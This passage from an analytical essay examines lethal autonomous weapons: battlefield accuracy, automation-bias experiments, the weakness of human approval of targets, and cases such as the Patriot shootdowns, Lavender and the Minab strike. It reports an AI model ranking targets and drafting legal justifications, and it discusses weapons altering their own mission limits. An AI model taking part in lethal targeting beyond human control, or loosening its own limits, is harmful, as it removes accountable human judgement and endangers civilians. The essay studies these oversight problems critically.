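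Only the last two items could involve a weapon that fires without a human choosing its target, and most of the American examples do not go that far. The paper describes the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of US sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence that precision can reduce the number of bombs needed, but people had chosen the bridge as the target. The CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions search for tanks and armoured vehicles, is a closer precedent for an autonomous weapon, but the paper does not report how often it hit the wrong target.

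Russia took a similar position at a September 2026 meeting on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate said that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. He also said autonomous weapons had great advantages for complying with the law. Russia accepted that humans must control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. India was less categorical, but warned against stigmatising new technology and wanted any future rules to allow legitimate research.

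Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but that does not show that any particular weapon can comply with it or would do better than soldiers. Anews, reporting on the treaty talks in November 2026, describes the International Committee of the Red Cross's contrary view that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians. Both positions therefore depend partly on how the weapons perform.

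### Why a good test score may not last

Developers usually measure a recognition program's error rate on a test set, a collection of images not used to train it. Even if that rate is low, it may be higher on the battlefield, though the program works exactly as it did in the test.

A much larger share of a program's targets can be wrong in war than in a test if civilian vehicles are more common there. Suppose a program correctly flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones. In a test with 1,000 vehicles of each kind, it flags 950 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about 1 per cent of its targets are wrong. If an army then uses it in a town with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it will flag nine or ten military vehicles and about ten civilian ones, so roughly half of its targets will be wrong.

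Enemies also adapt. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the American defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an exercise in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect US Marines as they walked around it. The next day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The program had learned to recognise walking Marines, so it missed them when they moved differently or disguised themselves.

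In that exercise the robot only missed its targets, which endangers no civilians. But an army whose weapons keep missing will want to broaden their target profiles. If enemy soldiers start using civilian vans, a profile broad enough to include those vans will also include vans that civilians are using. Retraining on new images helps until the enemy changes tactics again.

Surrender is harder still, because soldiers do it in many ways and often in confusion. They may raise their hands, drop their weapons, wave a cloth or simply stop moving. A man lying still may be unconscious or a sniper. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone. Image recognition has improved greatly since Arkin wrote, and current software may recognise raised hands in a clear picture. To replace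 those operators, it would also have to interpret an unfamiliar gesture from a moving drone and break off an attack it had already begun.

### When a more accurate weapon does more harm

Even if an autonomous weapon keeps its lower error rate on the battlefield, civilians may not be safer overall, because the army using it may attack more often. Suppose that an army relying on human judgement makes 100 attacks, of which 10 are wrongful. It then buys autonomous weapons, which halve the error rate to 5 per cent. Because the weapons are cheap and put none of its own soldiers at risk, the army makes 400 attacks, of which 20 are wrongful, twice as many as before.

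These figures are invented, but in general an army that halves its error rate reduces the number of wrongful attacks only if it makes fewer than twice as many attacks as before. In this example, the break-even point is 200 attacks. One objection Arkin listed was that such weapons might make it easier to go to war, though he thought there were good answers to it.

The example can also support the case for the weapons. The army made 90 lawful attacks before and 380 afterwards, so wrongful attacks fell from one for every 9 lawful ones to one for every 19. If the army needed those 380 attacks to stop an invasion, and would otherwise have made them with its old weapons, the new ones spared many civilians. If it made the extra 290 only because attacks had become cheap, more civilians suffered with less justification. The count also treats all wrongful attacks as equal, although a small drone that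 hits the wrong car usually does less damage than an artillery barrage. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks, the harm each one caused, and a judgement about what the army would have done without the new weapons.

### What Ukraine has shown about accuracy

The most widely quoted figure on battlefield accuracy comes from a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She found that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without it (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that the report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers. The interviewees know the weapons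 well, but interviews are not a controlled comparison, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting good results.

Another limitation for this debate is that the figure shows only how often a drone reaches its target, and in most of these systems a human has chosen that target. Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that these systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently. If an operator mistakes a farmer's van for an army vehicle, better guidance makes the farmer more likely to die.

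Ukraine ran a larger test in 2026. The defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, tested guidance modules from seven companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). Each drone flew two kilometres, locked on to a moving vehicle from more than 500 metres away and attacked it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. The vehicle was lightly armoured, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*.

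With so few attempts, the pass mark is weak evidence of reliability. A module that hits its target half the time would have a 50 per cent chance of passing. Published accounts of the trial do not mention civilian vehicles, decoys or people trying to surrender, so it tested guidance more than the ability to identify legitimate targets. The ministry also said that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Guided drones may have replaced manually flown ones, so Ukraine's total attacks did not necessarily rise tenfold, but the increase shows how quickly a method can spread before anyone publishes evidence of how many civilians it harms.

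Some Ukrainian weapons have come closer to full autonomy. In June 2025 Ukraine used lorries to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases and said it had hit 41 aircraft. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. Parked bombers are unusually easy to distinguish from civilian objects. An industry expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a harder case, in which an operator could guide a drone to an area and leave it to search there. He warned that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight might lead the drone to threaten friendly troops or civilians.

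No government has published the figures that would settle Arkin's claim. These would include how many attacks autonomous weapons have made after choosing their own targets, how many of those hit civilians or people who had surrendered, and how human crews did in similar conditions. The first number is hard to establish because the public often cannot tell how much a human was involved in a strike. In October 2026, officials running a new Pentagon programme for autonomous weapons wrote that combat performance would help determine which systems the programme expanded, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. That could produce useful evidence if "performance" includes wrongful attacks and the Pentagon publishes the results.

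### Defibrillators, brakes and driverless cars

People already trust some machines to act in emergencies without human approval. Defenders of autonomous weapons often cite these machines, and the 2018 American paper began with driverless cars and surgery. CNAS, another Washington think tank, argued in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it makes little sense to ban weapons based on today's technology. It asked whether the sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians could also be used in weapons.

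An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. The patient may be unconscious, and waiting for a doctor's approval could be fatal. A trial published in 2002 followed 1,232 heart-attack survivors with weakened hearts for an average of 20 months. Of the patients with a defibrillator, 14.2 per cent died, compared with 19.8 per cent of those without one. However, 11.5 per cent of the patients with a defibrillator received at least one inappropriate shock. Doctors can weigh those shocks against the lives saved because the trial measured both.

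Automatic emergency braking shows how much performance can depend on conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that the systems roughly halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front. Versions that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, but it found no benefit in the dark on unlit roads. The overall figure hid this limitation, which appeared without anyone trying to deceive the systems.

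The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same four cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

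This is far stronger evidence than anything public about autonomous weapons, but it has limits. Waymo employees carried out the study. It covered ordinary streets, not motorways, in cities where it rarely snows, and the results do not apply to other companies' cars. The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss some crashes, so the researchers had to adjust the figures. Serious crashes were also so rare that the estimates for them have a wide margin of error. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, so the study covered too few miles to show by itself whether the cars reduce deaths.

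### Preventing death and choosing to kill

The kind of record that Waymo has is much harder to collect for autonomous weapons. A brake or a defibrillator is meant to prevent deaths, so a death suggests that something may have gone wrong, and someone will usually investigate it. An autonomous weapon used against people kills when it works as intended, so a death alone does not show whether the attack was lawful. Investigators have to find out who the victim was and what he was doing, perhaps in territory that the enemy controls. An army also has military reasons to keep its own record secret.

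The people at risk are also in different positions. A patient with a defibrillator usually agreed to it and may benefit from it. A pedestrian did not agree to share the road with a driverless car, but its designers want it to avoid her. An autonomous weapon's designers want it to hit the people it selects, so those people have a strong reason to mislead it.

These differences are large enough to justify limiting the panel's rule to machines that choose to kill. Under the narrower rule, Phalanx could shoot at missiles without approval for each shot, but a sentry robot could not decide by itself to shoot a gunman who was about to fire into a crowd. Like the brake, the robot would be used to prevent deaths, but it would do so by selecting a person to kill. Anyone who defends the rule has to accept that people could die because of it in such a case.

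An army might one day publish independently checked records showing that its autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than well-trained crews and had not led it to attack more often. For people who judge weapons by results, the case for a ban would then be very weak, and Arkin would see a possible duty to use the weapons. Opponents could still appeal to dignity or to what combatants owe each other, but they would have to explain why those objections mattered more than the civilian lives the weapons would save.

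## Human approval of each decision and how well it works

The most common way to keep machines from making life-and-death decisions is to have a person approve each one. Software can then do almost all of the finding and choosing of targets, as long as someone agrees before an attack begins. The protection this gives depends on how often the person refuses, and on whether the refused targets are ones that should not be attacked.

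When software nominates a target, the reviewer sees it on a display that may include a picture, a location, a label such as "naval headquarters" and a confidence score. The reviewer has limited time and may or may not have information from other sources, such as a recent photograph or a report from troops nearby.

### What a reviewer can add

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares attacks without review and attacks with three different reviewers.

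| Review | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Catches 20% of wrong targets, rejects 5% of right ones | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Catches 80% of wrong targets, rejects 5% of right ones | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Rejects 20% of all targets at random | 80 | 720 | 10.0% |

An army can truthfully say that a human approved every attack whether its reviewers catch a fifth of the software's mistakes, which hardly improves on the software alone, or four-fifths, which removes most of the danger. The rejection rate is also a poor measure of how well review works, because a reviewer who rejects at random can turn down more targets than either without changing the error rate among those approved.

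Rejecting a correct target can also do harm. If the target is a missile heading for a ship, the crew could die.

A larger number of attacks can cancel the gain from human review, as it can with more accurate weapons. At an 80 per cent catch rate, 10,000 nominations with the same share of errors would lead to 200 wrongful attacks. A reviewer with a tenth of the time for each target would probably also catch fewer mistakes.

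More accurate software can make the reviewer's job harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them and rejects 5 per cent of the rest will stop 8 wrongful attacks and about 50 lawful ones. Most of her disagreements with the software will be mistakes, and if someone tells her this, she may learn to stop disagreeing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review that similarly found that people wrongly deferred more often to consistently accurate software than to software whose accuracy varied.

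### Experiments on trusting the machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, people may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the software did not flag it. The main experiments on military decisions have measured only how often people follow wrong advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before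 deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

The 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Accuracy was 72.1 per cent before the robot's advice and 53.8 per cent in those rounds. In an online version with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67.3 per cent and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants were less willing to switch when they had first identified the people in the image as civilians.

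These rates are alarming, but the participants could check the robot's opinion only against a doubtful memory. Those in the online version also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them a reason to defer to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers who have no information of their own. Holbrook and colleagues did not design it to resemble real targeting, and did not recruit people with military expertise.

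Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did so 23 per cent of the time.

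Among people advised by the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Switching includes following good advice, so these figures measure the AI's influence more than they measure error.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

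Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they could not prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they scored much better in practice rounds, at 77 per cent against the civilians' 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. The total seems to include every easier round with AI advice, so many of these people had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 45 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that people distrust algorithms.

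The cadets' results look much better than those of Holbrook's participants, partly because Holbrook and colleagues measured reversals only when the robot disagreed. But the cadets could also compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants could not see the missing symbol again. People seem to resist bad advice more often when they can check it.

The researchers in all these experiments scripted or randomised the advice instead of using a current AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that automation bias persists with newer tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Fluent chatbots may also lead people to overestimate how much they understand. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who received fluent help with office tasks felt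 that they understood a great deal but learned the least.

Some evidence also suggests that people treat machine advice with healthy suspicion. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical dilemmas, no participant who received a machine's advice mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. However, these were participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and people may distrust a machine's advice on ethics but still accept its identification of a truck as the enemy's.

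### When two judges are worse than one

Even a reviewer who resists bad advice may make the combined result worse by overruling the machine when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well humans, AI and the two together performed the same task. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in the approval step.

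On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small. When humans outperformed the AI, the combination did better than humans alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed humans, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

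In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

The experiments varied widely, mostly took place outside real workplaces and predate current models. Still, they create a problem for anyone who defends human approval only because it prevents mistakes. As software improves at a task, the reviewer may eventually cause more mistakes than she catches. Anyone who judges weapons by results would then want to remove her, or give her only the part of the decision that people still do better.

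For now, that part may be quite large. A program might recognise vehicles better than any analyst but lack the information that one of them is taking children to school. Judging whether expected civilian harm is excessive involves no fixed set of answers and no known right one, unlike most tasks in the pooled experiments.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Governments often require human oversight without checking whether it works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials can overrule the software, and some ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot provide the protection these policies promise.

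Green also argued that the policies do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting flawed software and by reducing the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for its effects. An agency can point to the official who approves each result to justify a faulty program it could not otherwise defend. He wanted agencies to show that a program was appropriate and that the proposed oversight would work, and to present that case to the public before using the program.

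Researchers have proposed several ways to redesign the review. One is to make people reach their own decision before they see the machine's, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that have reduced over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying this for lethal decisions too, though the success they cite was in an experiment about planning healthy meals. Explaining the machine's output to reviewers has had mixed effects. Vaccaro and colleagues propose giving the machine only the subtasks at which it is clearly better than people. Only three of the experiments they found had fixed such a division in advance, and the average gain could have been due to chance.

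*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as more a problem of organisation than of screen design. On this view, a better display will not make up for too many cases or for superiors who expect approval. The book also points out that existing models of oversight assume a program that gives a person one output at a time, which does not fit AI agents well because they carry out long series of actions.

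The results with birds and cadets suggest that people can sometimes oversee algorithms, so Green's pessimism is too sweeping if he means they never can. His complaint about policies is stronger, because a rule that only requires a human reviewer is satisfied whether the reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors or 20 per cent. Agencies could measure the catch rate by slipping known errors into the reviewer's queue, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners' screens. Agencies would need to repeat the test because behaviour changes with time. Judges in Kentucky, for example, adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

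### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A human reviewer may add little under pressure, as when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

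A British Ministry of Defence inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to automated settings.

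The crew did roughly what their training had taught them, so it would be unfair to blame their decision on individual bias alone. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if an army's procedures require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, senior commanders are at fault. They also cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew made the opposite mistake of disregarding the ship's computers. Simply telling operators to distrust their machines would therefore risk other disasters.

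### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account of Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The main sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the military relied on it heavily early in the war, although a check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

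Checking that the person marked was a man would catch the software's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male civilian. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and it described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders demanded.

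To settle the dispute, people outside the military would need records of how long reviewers took, what else they consulted and how many names they rejected. The explanation about commanders does not remove the concern, because if commanders accept less certainty, more of the names that reach reviewers will be wrong and reviewers will have to catch more mistakes.

### Minab and the 2026 war on Iran

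The largest known use of AI-assisted targeting began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir built to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the system helped identify priority targets and choose weapons. With its help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls ten times what was possible before.

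Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that, in earlier use, 20 people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

Accounts differ on what the AI did. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ranked targets inside Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude was only one part of a larger system. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

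On the first day, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but walls had separated it from the base for about a decade. Members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had picked the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target.

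Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) gave the first detailed account of how the school came to be hit. Former officials told him that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have checked it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Their outdated information gave them little reason to doubt that it was military, though an internet search could have revealed the school.

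Investigators later found that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but had used a tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody corrected the entry. Central Command checked its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out an optional procedure for vetting the intelligence behind them.

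Accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry complicate the claim that AI was not to blame. Summarising a Bloomberg report from September 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff, and said the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

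These accounts are compatible. The false entry existed before Maven processed it, so the software did not create the target. But if staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they showed a kind of automation bias that the military experiments did not test. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out, nothing published so far shows that AI chose to attack the school by itself.

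American forces had made similar mistakes before, and human approval had not prevented those either. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike in the same country that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and added AI checks of the intelligence behind targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. An automatic comparison with public maps might well have found the school. But staff who expected Maven to warn them about old data may expect even more of a tool built to do so. If it missed something, they would be as exposed as before.

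A reviewer who approves targets one at a time can establish that a building is a barracks without considering the larger question of whether destroying it will help to end the war. In the Iran war, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, but Iran was still fighting nearly nine months into the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

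### When approval is more than a formality

Jungherr and colleagues note that a human who is formally in the loop must also be able to understand what the system is doing, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome. The experiments and field cases suggest what an organisation must provide to make this possible.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what they have to find out. Confirming that a picture shows a tank may take seconds, but finding out who uses a building may take half an hour or more. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, or more than 60 people working an eight-hour shift. Armies can do much of this work before a war, when they have more time, but somebody still has to check for changes shortly before each attack.

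Giving reviewers more time achieves little unless they also have evidence from a different source than the nomination. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong targets in the earlier example come from false database entries, and that the reviewer checks the same database. Even if she catches 80 per cent of the other 40, she will approve 68 wrong targets, and 7.4 per cent of all approved targets will be wrong instead of 2.3 per cent. A second reviewer using the same database would miss the same 60. At Minab, a current photograph or an internet search would have helped more than another reviewer's approval.

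The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse. She should be able to reject a target because the evidence is weak, without proving that the software is wrong. An attack should not go ahead merely because her time has run out. Superiors can take this authority away without changing any rule if they praise fast approvals and question every rejection, and the reviewer may then do little more than take the blame.

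Finally, the number of targets has to fit the number of competent reviewers. Software like Maven makes it easy to nominate targets, so commanders are tempted to order more strikes and allow less time for each review. An army that took approval seriously would work out how many targets its staff could properly check in a day and strike no more than that. It could make exceptions for emergencies, but would have to accept that approval then protects people less.

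Some weapons cannot meet these conditions. The crew of a ship defended by Phalanx has no time to gather independent evidence, and requiring them to press a button before it fires would add delay but little judgement. People influence such a weapon mainly through the decisions they make before they switch it on.

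## Limits set before a system acts

The main alternative to approving each attack is for people to decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and to keep some means of stopping it. Before switching on the Phalanx gun, for example, a crew decides which directions it will cover, what kinds of approaching object count as threats and when to switch it off again. This method suits weapons that act too quickly for a person to review each attack or that lose radio contact, and people can make these choices while they still have time to gather evidence. Its weakness is that people must judge a whole range of possible attacks, most of which nobody has pictured in detail.

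Very tight limits can amount to choosing the target. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons said in September 2026 that he thought officers who pick out a particular formation of vehicles have determined the group of targets themselves. In his view, a weapon still counts as autonomous if officers give it a category, such as tanks, and it identifies which objects fit that category.

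### Meaningful human control

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the British campaign group Article 36. By 2014 the phrase was central to the UN talks. It means that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon to answer for its effects. Someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them does not have this control. Liu and Xu note that the term still has no agreed definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

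In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, tried to make the idea precise. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for control over a machine:

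- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts change so that these people would have good reason not to attack, the system does not attack.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and knows that others can rightly hold him or her responsible for them.

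Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon or approve its attacks. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target may still fail the tracing condition because he understands too little about where the targets came from.

The Israeli munition Harpy illustrates the conditions. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) includes it among systems similar to Phalanx. Harpy circles over an area until it detects certain radar signals, then dives onto the transmitter and explodes. Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars so that aircraft can pass safely. In a desert where every radar is military and stands alone, Harpy does what the commander has reason to want. If the enemy puts a radar on a hospital roof, the commander has a strong reason to hold off, but Harpy cannot detect patients and will dive anyway. Whether Harpy satisfies tracking therefore depends on where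 it is used. The commander can confine it to an area that her staff have checked, which keeps it away from situations in which it cannot respond to what matters.

Tracing can fail because knowledge is divided. Harpy's engineers may know which civilian signals could confuse it, while the commander knows which transmitters are in the area. If nobody knows both, nobody understands what the weapon is likely to do there. Article 36 (2025) similarly complained that the draft then under discussion in Geneva did not clearly require users to adequately understand a system and its potential effects where they use it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further, stating that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

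The theory is more useful for identifying when control is missing than for deciding how much is enough. A designer, a commander and a military lawyer may have different reasons, and it is hard to test whether software would respond to a reason that has not yet arisen. An officer planning a mission needs a more definite limit, such as a number of minutes or square kilometres.

### The measures in the December 2025 draft

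The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, used a more flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December. This phrase allowed the human role to vary with the weapon and the circumstances. Paragraph 6 of the draft's third part required such judgement and control to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with international law. Paragraph 7 listed five measures by which states should ensure this.

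| Measure in paragraph 7 | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| A. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics | Nobody judges whether the attack is lawful |
| B. Ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The weapon meets situations nobody considered, or repeats a mistake many times |
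| C. Ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | The weapon loosens its own limits, for example by learning during the mission |
| D. Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself | The situation changes after launch, or the weapon remains dangerous after its mission |
| E. Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects | The weapon strays among civilians or attacks things they use |

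The measures depend on one another. A limit on area achieves little if the software can extend it, so C matters more as weapons learn during use. D allows either a self-destruct timer or a radio link for calling off the munition. A munition with only the timer would satisfy D, although nobody could call it off if a school bus drove up to its target. But when the enemy is jamming the radio, the timer may be the only safeguard that works.

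None of the measures includes a number. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed this out about a later draft, which set no maximum area or duration, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An army could draw a perimeter around a whole province, leave a weapon there for a month and say it had limited both area and duration. The delegate took the lack of thresholds as a reason to make all the measures compulsory, since states would still choose the details. Israel and Canada saw the measures as tools to use where circumstances called for them.

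The GGE adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. In a later United Nations transcript, the chair summarises the report as requiring "control and human judgment", specifying how people exercise them and including measures for doing so. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the group removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, in the final negotiations. The report also leaves out ethical considerations, which measure A had included in December. An army could therefore follow the report and the law without considering whether killing by machine offends human dignity.

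States also disagreed about the new word order. Britain supported it because armies rely on some technical controls, while the legal judgement must be human. Pakistan objected that "control and human judgment" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked states to attach the word "human" to both terms. The objection has some force because, although software that checks a drone's position against a map is a useful kind of control, a person still has to draw the boundary on the map.

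### Area, time and the number of attacks

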